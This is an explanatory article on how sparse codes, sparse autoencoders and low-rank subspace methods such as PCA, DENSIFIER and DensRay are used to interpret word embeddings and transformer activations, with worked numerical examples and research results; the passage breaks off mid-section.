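# Sparsity and low-rank subspaces as tools for interpreting neural text models

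## What sparsity and low rank do to a text representation

Neural text models, such as those in translation systems, search engines and chatbots, represent each word or sentence as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors support good predictions, but a person can learn almost nothing by looking at one. To make the vectors easier to interpret, researchers often impose a constraint such as sparsity or low rank, though both discard information. Sparsity describes each vector with a few active units from a large set, while low rank describes all the vectors with a few shared directions.

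### From text to activations

A model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. (The term also covers a vector that stands for a whole sentence or document.) Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe stop there, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. A transformer, the design behind current chatbots, then revises the vector layer by layer. Its attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward blocks transform each token's vector separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at a given layer as the input embedding plus everything that the attention modules and feed-forward blocks have added so far. This vector is the token's activation, or hidden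 state, at that layer.

Some coordinates of an activation track one feature of the text, such as past tense or negative sentiment. Many others are harder to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features with no apparent connection. For example, one neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

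The choice of axes is part of the trouble. Inside a feed-forward block, a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the individual coordinates matter to the computation. Barez and colleagues explain that the running sum between layers has no such special coordinates. Rotating its coordinates, and the weights to match, would leave the network computing the same thing, so there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with a coordinate there.

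The superposition hypothesis adds a second reason, which is that a model may store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate responds to all three colours and the second to both green and blue, so neither represents a single colour. Each colour can still be recovered. For example, measuring the vector for red along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only red. This method becomes inaccurate when colours occur together. Red plus green gives half-strength red and half-strength green, and all three colours together cancel to zero.

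So the arrangement pays only if features rarely coincide. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions, varied how often the features appeared, and found a sharp change in how the networks stored them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment at a larger size. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features shared dimensions when each was absent from 30% of the inputs, and none had a dimension to itself when each was absent from 80%. With as many dimensions as features, sharing never occurred. (A first run seemed to show it there too, but the effect vanished once Bal trained the networks for longer.)

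It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and give two reasons for caution. First, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. Second, the methods that extract readable features from activations can succeed even when there is no superposition, so their success does not confirm it.

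### A penalty on the code

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, one way to read it is to work out which features are active and how strongly. This can work even when there are far more possible features than dimensions. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) take the relevant bound from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements. If at most K of N possible features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows like K log(N/K). For a million features with 50 active at a time, that is about 500 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

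A dictionary D is a set of directions, usually more than the activation has dimensions. A code z holds one coefficient per direction, and the reconstruction Dz is the sum of the directions weighted by those coefficients. L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients in z, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. A sparse code has a small L0, but the activation it describes remains as dense as before.

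The obvious goal would be a small reconstruction error with a small L0. Finding the best such code is computationally intractable in general, and L0 also gives a training procedure nothing to follow, because moving a coefficient from 0.4 to 0.3 leaves the count unchanged. L1 falls with every such step. The standard objective therefore uses it as the penalty:

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation, the first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the weight λ sets how strongly large codes are penalized. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise halving every coefficient and doubling every direction would halve the penalty without making the code sparser. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn a dictionary and a quick way to compute the codes.

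An example with three coefficients shows what the penalty does. Let the dictionary be orthonormal, meaning that its directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and let x have exact coefficients (3.0, 0.4, 0.2), with λ = 1. Because the directions are at right angles, we can treat each coefficient c separately and choose the z that minimises (c − z)² + |z|. For positive c, the minimum is at z = c − 0.5, or at zero if c is below 0.5, so the code is (2.5, 0, 0). Theodoridis, Kopsinis and Slavakis (2012), in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing*, derive the general rule, called soft thresholding, which moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero.

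| Code | L0 | L1 | Squared error | Energy lost | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 0.4, 0.2) | 3 | 3.6 | 0 | 0% | 3.60 |
| (2.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 4.9% | 2.95 |
| (3.0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 2.2% | 3.20 |

The last row keeps the largest coefficient at 3.0. It is as sparse as the row above and loses less than half as much energy, but it scores worse on the objective because cutting 3.0 to 2.5 adds only 0.25 to the error and takes 0.5 off the penalty. This effect is called shrinkage, and it means that a coefficient read as the strength of a feature will be too low, even when the feature is plainly present.

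The same bias appears in trained sparse autoencoders. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces it to the L1 penalty, which influences both which units are active and how active they are, and proposes an encoder that determines the two separately. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients, a method called TopK. The paper also tests directly for shrinkage by fixing which units are active, then adjusting their values for the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in networks trained with L1 but not in those trained with TopK. In Bal's toy setting, the same adjustment raised the L1 values by 22.5% and lowered the TopK values by 0.05%.

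Hard cut-offs are unstable, as Theodoridis and colleagues point out. A threshold of 0.5 keeps a coefficient of 0.51 unchanged but sets one of 0.49 to zero, so a slight change in the input can change which units appear in the code.

### The best few directions

Low rank works on the whole collection of vectors at once. Stack the activations of many tokens as the rows of a matrix X. The rank of X is the number of independent directions needed to build all its rows. A rank-k approximation picks one subspace with k directions and projects every row onto it, which means keeping the part of the vector that lies in the subspace and discarding the part at right angles to it. The objective is

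minimise ‖X − Y‖² over all matrices Y of rank k

where the double bars now stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This problem has an exact solution, which Eckart and Young published in 1936. The singular value decomposition writes X as a sum of rank-one layers. Each layer is a single direction together with a weight for every token, and its singular value gives its size. Keep the k largest layers and drop the rest, and no other matrix of rank k comes closer to X.

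Suppose the singular values are 4, 2 and 1. The layers are at right angles to one another, so the squared singular values add up to the total energy, 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. A rank-1 reconstruction keeps 16/21 of the energy, or 76.2%, and a rank-2 reconstruction keeps 20/21, or 95.2%. Subtracting the average activation from every row first turns the procedure into principal component analysis (PCA). The shares are then the explained variance, the fraction of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction keeps.

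Explained variance is a poor guide to importance because it measures size. A feature that occurs in a handful of sentences adds little to the total variance, even if it is strong in those sentences, and it could lie entirely within the 1/21 that the rank-2 approximation drops.

A rank-2 approximation puts every token in the same plane, while a sparse dictionary of 1,000 directions with two active at a time allows a different plane for each token, defined by one of 499,500 possible pairs of directions.

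### A subspace without axes

Low rank leaves one thing open that matters a great deal for interpretation. Write the approximation as a product AB, where the rows of B are k directions and the rows of A give each token's coordinates along them. Take any invertible k-by-k matrix R. Then

(AR)(R⁻¹B) = A(RR⁻¹)B = AB

Replacing the coordinates A with AR and the directions B with R⁻¹B, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the fit unchanged. The data determine the subspace but not the axes within it, so a good fit is no reason to think that "direction 3" means anything.

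The argument applies to widely used word embeddings. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) showed that the objectives of latent semantic analysis, word2vec and GloVe depend only on a product of two matrices. Researchers usually compare such embeddings by the angles between word vectors. Rotating the vectors preserves those angles, but applying a general invertible matrix can change them, so two equally optimal embeddings can score differently on a word-similarity test. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves that, in one of a K-dimensional model's two tables of vectors, one can set K rows to any K linearly independent vectors and adjust everything else to match without changing the likelihood of any possible dataset.

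The singular value decomposition returns particular axes, in order of size, because of conventions that don't refer to meaning. Carrington and colleagues show that requiring perpendicular directions, a descending order and a rule for signs makes the solution unique, and they add that a mathematically natural choice isn't necessarily the best one for a task.

Sparsity can give a better reason to choose one set of axes over another. Suppose two tokens have coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a plane. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The fit and the vector lengths stay the same, but the number of non-zero coordinates rises from two to four and the total L1 norm from 2 to 2.83, so a sparsity criterion selects the original axes.

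Since the 1930s, psychologists have rotated the factors behind test scores until each person or question loads on only a few. Statisticians objected that every rotation fits equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2020) showed in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that this objection holds when the underlying factors are Gaussian, because that distribution looks the same from every angle. If the factors are independent and heavier-tailed than a Gaussian, the Varimax rotation can recover them, up to order and sign. A factor that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time always meets the heavy-tail condition. In a matrix recording which of 102,660 words occur in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the leading principal components showed streaks running out from the centre at odd angles, and Varimax aligned these streaks with the axes.

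The result of a rotation depends on its assumptions, because the procedure returns axes for any data, even data with no sparse structure. The rotated values are only approximately sparse. Analysts commonly treat the small ones as zero, but Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Guide for Sparse PCA* that this can mislead, since a different subset of variables may approximate the data better.

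### Four questions about the result

A researcher can impose sparsity or low rank at several places. Sparsity on the input means basing a decision on a few words of the text. For activations, the researcher can use a sparse code or a small subspace. The researcher can also train a model with most of its weights at zero, or with low-rank weight matrices.

Four criteria apply to the resulting representation, wherever the constraint is placed. Readability is whether a person can say what a unit means. A common test mixes an intruder word with the words that most activate a unit and asks people to pick out the intruder. Information kept is how much of the original survives, measured by explained variance or by the model's performance when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Faithfulness is whether the explanation matches what the model computes, which usually takes an intervention to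 establish. Usefulness is how well the result helps with a task, such as detecting or changing a behaviour, compared with simpler methods.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has recovered the true features. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on a toy network that held 22 known features in eight dimensions. With about 13 active units, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but only 11% of the true features had a close match in the dictionary. With four active units, reconstruction error was 34 times larger, but every feature had a close match.

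Even a unit that closely matched a feature could fail to detect it. For 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained autoencoder, and 17 of 22 in a poor one, the matching unit never fired when the feature was present. Some of these failures came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions along one line, where a single unit matches both but fires for only one. In five such pairs, switching the unit off had no effect on the feature it missed, but pushing the activation along the unit's direction still worked well for controlling that feature in the network's output.

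## The case for sparse codes: from word vectors to sparse autoencoders

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) argues for sparse word vectors using "feature norming" studies, in which psychologists ask people to list the properties of a thing. Most people give a few characteristic properties, and the lists for different things overlap little. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but would not mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. Word vectors modelled on these lists would be sparse, giving each word only a few of many possible properties, and non-negative, recording only properties that the word has.

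Separately from sparsity, requiring coefficients to be non-negative makes a code easier to interpret. The parts can only add up, so a person can read the code as a list of what is present. If coefficients could be negative, one part could cancel another, and both ends of every dimension would need a name.

### Three sparse codes for words

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embeddings in 2012. They started from statistics on which words occur together in text and factored them into a shared dictionary and one code per word. The objective is the penalized one from the previous section with a condition added:

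minimise Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ), with every coefficient of zᵢ at zero or above

Here xᵢ holds the statistics for word i and zᵢ is its code.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applies sparse coding to finished word vectors, so its method works on the output of any embedding system. The objective includes an extra term, τ‖D‖², that penalizes long dictionary directions, because longer directions would allow smaller coefficients and so a lower L1 penalty. One version of the method allows negative coefficients, while another forbids them and replaces every non-zero value with 1, so that a word either has a property or lacks it. Clustering words into 100 groups by their binary vectors put "dress", "shirt" and "pants" in one group and years from the 1960s and 1970s in another. The sparse vectors scored higher on average than the originals,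 75.2 against 71.0, across a set of word-similarity and text-classification tasks.

Sparse codes can contain almost as many non-zero numbers as the dense vectors they replace. Faruqui and colleagues turned GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which 91% were zero, leaving about 270 non-zero numbers per word. Any gain in readability therefore has to come from how the codes group words.

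SPINE also starts from finished vectors, but it computes the codes with a small neural network that has 1,000 units, each with an activation between 0 and 1. The training loss has three terms:

reconstruction loss + average sparsity loss + partial sparsity loss

The average sparsity loss penalizes any unit whose mean activation across the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A unit can satisfy such a limit without being sparse. With a limit of 0.5 and a vocabulary of four words, for example, activations of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would meet it just as well as (1, 1, 0, 0). The partial sparsity loss therefore adds a penalty of a(1 − a) for every activation a. The penalty is 0.25 for each word in the first case and zero in the second, so training pushes each activation toward 0 or 1.

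Subramanian and colleagues tried an L1 penalty in place of these two terms and got less coherent dimensions for the same reconstruction error. They attribute this partly to L1 measuring only the total activity, not how it is spread. In a code with two units, for example, the L1 penalty is the same whether one unit is on for every word and the other for none, or each is on for half the words. The average sparsity loss penalizes the first arrangement, in which neither unit distinguishes one word from another.

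Even so, a limit of 0.15 over 1,000 units allows an average word the equivalent of 150 fully active units, far more than the handful of properties that people list.

### Spotting the intruder

Researchers use the word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models, to find out whether people can make sense of a dimension. The experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on the dimension and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top 10% of another. A judge sees the five words in random order and picks the one that does not belong, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. In an example from Faruqui and colleagues, the words are "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", and the intruder is "identity".

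Subramanian and colleagues ran the test on 300 dimensions from each set of vectors, choosing them at random for the sparse codes. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of their answers at random. The table shows the percentage of intruders found.

| Starting vectors | Original | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
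|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

People did little better than chance on the original dimensions, as expected if the axes of a dense embedding are arbitrary. With SPINE, they found the intruder about seven times in ten. All three workers chose the same word on nearly half of the SPINE questions, compared with about a fifth for the original vectors. The words grouped by each dimension are consistent with these scores. For "remote", SPINE's leading dimensions included one with "villages", "hamlet" and "huts" and another with "button", "click" and "keyboard", while one of GloVe's had "kashmir", "algorithms" and "heat".

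But the two sparse methods also differ by 40 points on GloVe and 33 on word2vec. Sparsity and non-negativity alone can't explain SPINE's result, because the rival method, as Subramanian and colleagues describe it, is also sparse and non-negative. They attribute SPINE's advantage to neural networks being more flexible than linear factorization. The loss terms probably matter too, given what happened when they substituted L1, though they judged that experiment with an automatic coherence score rather than human raters.

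Differences in tuning may also explain the result. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise that coherence score, which is known to track human judgements. Faruqui and colleagues had chosen theirs for performance on a word-similarity task, and the comparison used 1,000 dimensions for their method instead of the 3,000 they had chosen for GloVe.

Faruqui and colleagues reported intrusion-test scores of 57% for dense vectors and 71% for sparse ones. Their dense score is more than double the one in the SPINE study. One likely reason is that they tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors. Such differences make intrusion scores hard to compare across studies.

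The test also covers only the highest-ranked words in each dimension, so it can't detect a dimension whose four leading words belong together while its middling values mean something else. A code can easily score well on the test while performing badly on other tasks. In the extreme, a code with one dimension per word would be perfectly readable but would contain no information about how words relate. Subramanian and colleagues found that 2,000 or more units made the dimensions more coherent but severely hurt performance on other tasks. At 1,000 units the losses were modest. With GloVe as the starting point, accuracy at classifying questions rose from 82.8% to 88.2%, while agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell from 66.8 to 64.8.

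Two practical problems with sparse word codes carry over to later methods. First, training is unsupervised, so the dimensions have no labels, as *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) points out, and someone has to work out what each one means. Second, Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, observe that methods based on L1 or online dictionary learning tend to give different results from run to run. Labels assigned after one run may therefore not fit the next.

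### How a sparse autoencoder works

The SPINE study needed codes for only 17,000 words, but a transformer produces a new activation for every token in every context. Solving a separate optimisation problem for each activation is therefore impractical. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns an encoder that computes each code in a single pass.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose SAEs over classic dictionary-learning algorithms partly because they wanted to train on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE has nearly the same structure as a transformer's feed-forward block, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

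The encoder takes an activation x, subtracts a learned offset b, measures the result along many learned directions, adds a bias for each, and sets negative values to zero:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + b₁)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is the code, and each of its entries is a latent. There are usually more latents than dimensions in x, sometimes hundreds of times more. The decoder then multiplies each latent's value by that latent's dictionary direction and adds up the results:

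x̂ = W₂z + b

The columns of W₂ are the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to minimize the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ on average. The loss has no term for meaning, so a person or another language model names a latent afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

The encoder's bias works as a threshold. Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 0), which contains only the first feature, at strength 2. If the encoder uses the same directions, it computes 2.0 for the first latent and 1.2 for the second. The second value is nonzero only because the directions overlap. A bias of −1.2 on both latents removes it, but also reduces the correct value from 2.0 to 0.8.

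The L1 penalty shrinks the code further, as in the earlier example with three coefficients. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that correcting the values of the active latents closed only some of the reconstruction gap between L1 and TopK autoencoders. The rest must come from which latents were active or from the dictionary.

### Which latents stay active

Most newer SAE variants change the rule that decides which latents are active. For example, before any cut-off, four latents might have the values (5.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3) on token A and (3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 0.2) on token B.

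| Rule | Code for A | Code for B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a bias of −1 | (4.0, 0.2, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0) |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | (5.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 0) |
| TopK with k = 2 | (5.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (3.0, 2.8, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK with an average of 2 | (5.0, 0, 0, 0) | (3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 0) |

JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, which avoids the loss of strength in the first row. The jump makes the threshold hard to train because a tiny change in it usually has no effect on the output, so researchers use an approximate gradient. Gated SAEs also avoid the loss of strength, by computing separately which latents are active and how strongly.

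TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however complicated its context is, which its developers consider probably suboptimal. BatchTopK shares one budget across a batch of tokens, so one token can have three latents while another has one. When the trained SAE runs on a single token, there is no batch to share the budget across, so it keeps the latents whose activations exceed a threshold estimated during training.

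Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries of increasing size, each contained in the next, and require each one to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest dictionary has room only for broad features, so the latents added in the larger ones represent the finer distinctions.

No rule has been best on every measure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found TopK best overall among the rules it compared, with Gated SAEs close behind on reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that BatchTopK's results against JumpReLU are mixed on how well the language model still predicts text.

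The number of latents allowed to be active can matter more than the rule for selecting them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. With a real language model, nobody knows the right number in advance.

### From small models to GPT-4

Two groups showed in autumn 2023 that SAEs could find readable latents in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored latents automatically, using a method from Bills and colleagues. A language model reads texts that activate a latent, writes a description, and uses the description to predict the latent's activation on other texts. The score is the correlation between the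 predicted and actual activations.

In the early layers, the latents scored well above principal components, random directions and the model's own coordinates, but their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late latents may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which this kind of scoring ignores. Individual scores were also modest. The first five latents in one dictionary got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

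Their second experiment is more informative about sparsity itself. The model reads a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, and it should predict "Bob". The researchers wanted to edit the activations so that the model would respond as if the sentence had named Vanessa instead of Bob. For each latent in a chosen set, they subtracted its value in the Bob sentence from its value in the Vanessa sentence, multiplied the latent's direction by the difference, and added the result to the activation. This procedure does not change the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

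The sparse dictionary needed fewer and smaller edits than principal components to bring the predictions equally close to the target. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. This comparison is cleaner than the one between SPINE and the competing method, because only the penalty changes. But it covers one simple task, and dictionaries trained with stronger penalties could not bring the predictions as close to the target, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

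Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They examined a latent for Arabic script most thoroughly. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers fixed the latent at its maximum while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one by one would have missed the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first latent.

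They chose that latent because it was easy to check. To judge typical ones, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when people see only the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it depends on one rater, who was also an author. In an automated test, a language model read a description of a latent or neuron and predicted whether it would make a particular next token more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, while guessing would give 50%.

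A dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and conclude that finding the correct number of latents matters less than it might seem, since a smaller dictionary can summarize a larger one. Feature splitting also means that a single latent is not necessarily the smallest meaningful unit.

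It was still unclear whether these methods would work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. One latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages, and also to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

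Another latent fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and invalid function inputs, and Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents errors in code. Raising its activation made the model report an error in a correct program. Lowering it when the program was faulty made the model give the output the program would have produced without the bug.

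These examples are hand-picked, but a random sample of latents was also easier to explain than a random sample of neurons. The latents were mostly not copies of individual neurons, since for 82% of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a latent fires every time its concept appears than whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Larger dictionaries also wasted latents. In the one with 34 million, about 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

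In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's researchers reduced the share of dead latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains inactive latents to help explain the remaining error. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their SAE for GPT-4 were dead. Latents responded to a narrower range of inputs than the model's own coordinates, and their effects were narrower too. In tests on the much smaller GPT-2, removing one latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the model's next-token scores, while removing one of the model's own coordinates affected 60%.

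In the same study, the researchers warn that better reconstruction with fewer active latents is not always an improvement. An unlimited dictionary could give each activation its own latent, much like a word code with one dimension per word, and reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent. They also acknowledge that many activations of the GPT-4 latents still had no single clear meaning.

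### The argument since 2025

By 2025 researchers were comparing SAEs with simpler methods on specific tasks, where SAEs often did worse, and the argument for SAEs shifted towards discovery. A probe needs labelled examples of a feature someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE supplies a list of candidate features that researchers can search again for each new question. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider SAEs most compelling where "a reusable, fine-grained feature vocabulary" helps people find something new or compare many questions. They also accept a proven advantage in precision or efficiency as a reason to use SAEs. For a property known in advance, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe.

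Their survey includes examples of this work. Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied a language model as it solved reinforcement-learning problems from examples in its prompt, and linked latents to the quantities in a known learning algorithm. Kassem and colleagues (2025) used sparse codes to identify what an update had changed in a model, where the interesting differences are not known beforehand.

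Kim and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to remove the components associated with language identity from multilingual text embeddings, which helped a search system match documents by meaning across languages. This is evidence that the components are useful, but it does not establish that the original model computes with them.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also ask for more evidence for a latent's name than early work usually provided. They treat the name as a hypothesis and regard selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for it. A better label predicts the latent's activation on held-out texts. The strongest labels also stay accurate on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept but lack it, and distinguish the latent from its near neighbours. By that standard, the code-error latent's label is better supported than most, because Templeton and colleagues tested the latent on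 the English typo as well as the code bugs.

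## The case for low-dimensional subspaces

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each latent means. A researcher who already has a property in mind, such as sentiment or tense, can instead label some examples and search for the few directions that separate them by that property. The researcher therefore knows from the start what those directions are meant to represent.

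The earliest low-rank methods for text did not use labels either. In latent semantic analysis, which Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990, the analyst makes a table of how often each word occurs in each document and keeps the largest components of its singular value decomposition, often a few hundred. Words that occur in similar documents get similar vectors, even if they never occur together. PCA does much the same for activations, and researchers often plot the first two components as a map. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used such plots in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* and found that the outputs of attention modules and feed-forward blocks form clearly separate groups in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa. They also warn that a few unusually long vectors, such as those for the first token of a text, can hide the pattern in all the others.

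### Gathering a property into a few coordinates

A made-up example with four words shows how the direction of greatest variance can miss a property.

| Word | Original vector | Coordinate along (1, −1)/√2 | Coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | (2, 1) | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| peace | (4, 3) | 0.71 | 4.95 |
| hate | (1, 2) | −0.71 | 2.12 |
| war | (3, 4) | −0.71 | 4.95 |

Neither original coordinate separates the positive words from the negative ones. PCA would choose (1, 1)/√2 as its first component, because 80% of the variance lies along it, but that direction gives "love" and "hate" the same value. The second component has only 20% of the variance but separates the two groups perfectly.

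Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, developed a method called DENSIFIER to find such directions. It learns an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the whole embedding space so that the chosen property ends up in the first few coordinates. Let e be a word's original vector and P the operation that keeps those coordinates. Training uses pairs of labelled words v and w and has two objectives:

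maximise Σ ‖PQ(e_v − e_w)‖ over pairs with different labels

minimise Σ ‖PQ(e_v − e_w)‖ over pairs with the same label

A setting α between 0 and 1 weights the first objective, and 1 − α weights the second. Both objectives are needed. In the example, the two directions in the table tie on the first, with a total distance of 5.66 between words of opposite sentiment, but on the second, the sentiment direction scores 0 and the other scores 5.66.

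Because Q is orthogonal, the rotation loses no information, and anything unrelated to sentiment remains available in the other coordinates. But each step of gradient descent changes Q slightly, and the resulting matrix Q′ is usually not orthogonal. DENSIFIER therefore computes the singular value decomposition Q′ = USVᵀ after every step and replaces Q′ with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. This makes training sensitive to the step size, because after too large a step the replacement is practically a random new rotation. Rothe and colleagues started with large steps and made each one 1% smaller than the last. The training loss stayed flat at first, then fell steeply over about 50 steps.

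They tested the result by classifying English tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Accuracy was .666 with the original 400 dimensions, .662 with 40 and .646 with 4, and neither drop was statistically significant. Training ran about 21 times faster with 40 dimensions and 44 times faster with 4. However, the classifier also received other information about each word, including scores from sentiment lexicons, so the four coordinates were not its only source of sentiment information.

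Predicting the sentiment of individual words is a cleaner test, because it uses only the embedding. When Rothe and colleagues kept only the leading principal components, performance began to drop once they kept fewer than about 100. With DENSIFIER, it stayed almost the same down to a single dimension, and about 300 labelled words were enough to find that dimension. Training a small embedding from the start did not work as well. The rank correlation with human sentiment labels was .661 when DENSIFIER started from 400-dimensional Twitter vectors and .568 when it started from 60-dimensional ones. So word2vec seems to need hundreds of dimensions to learn sentiment from text, even though one dimension can represent it afterwards.

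Some properties are harder to concentrate in a small subspace than others. On English news vectors, the rank correlation was .622 for sentiment and .623 for concreteness, but only .361 for word frequency. Rothe and colleagues suggest that frequency is harder to capture because embeddings model a word's context, and rare words can appear in the same contexts as common ones.

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, removed the need for step-by-step training. They squared the distances in the two objectives, which for a single direction q turns the problem into

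maximise qᵀAq, with q of length one

where A is a matrix computed once from the differences between labelled words. The answer is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. This method, DensRay, matched DENSIFIER on average (.581 against .580 across eight tests) and avoided the occasional failures that re-orthogonalisation caused. An ordinary linear classifier, the support vector machine, did better than both at .618. The evidence for a sentiment direction therefore does not depend on DENSIFIER's particular objective.

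Dufter and Schütze also used DensRay to find a gender direction and delete it. Among a list of occupations, the largest difference between a word's similarity to "man" and to "woman" fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.11. Some difference remained, so one direction evidently did not hold all the gender information.

### The smallest subspace that suffices

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, asked how many dimensions a grammatical property needs in BERT and ELMo, two early models that give a word different vectors in different sentences. They define the smallest sufficient subspace as the one with the lowest dimension d that satisfies

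accuracy from the full vector − accuracy from d dimensions ≤ 0.05

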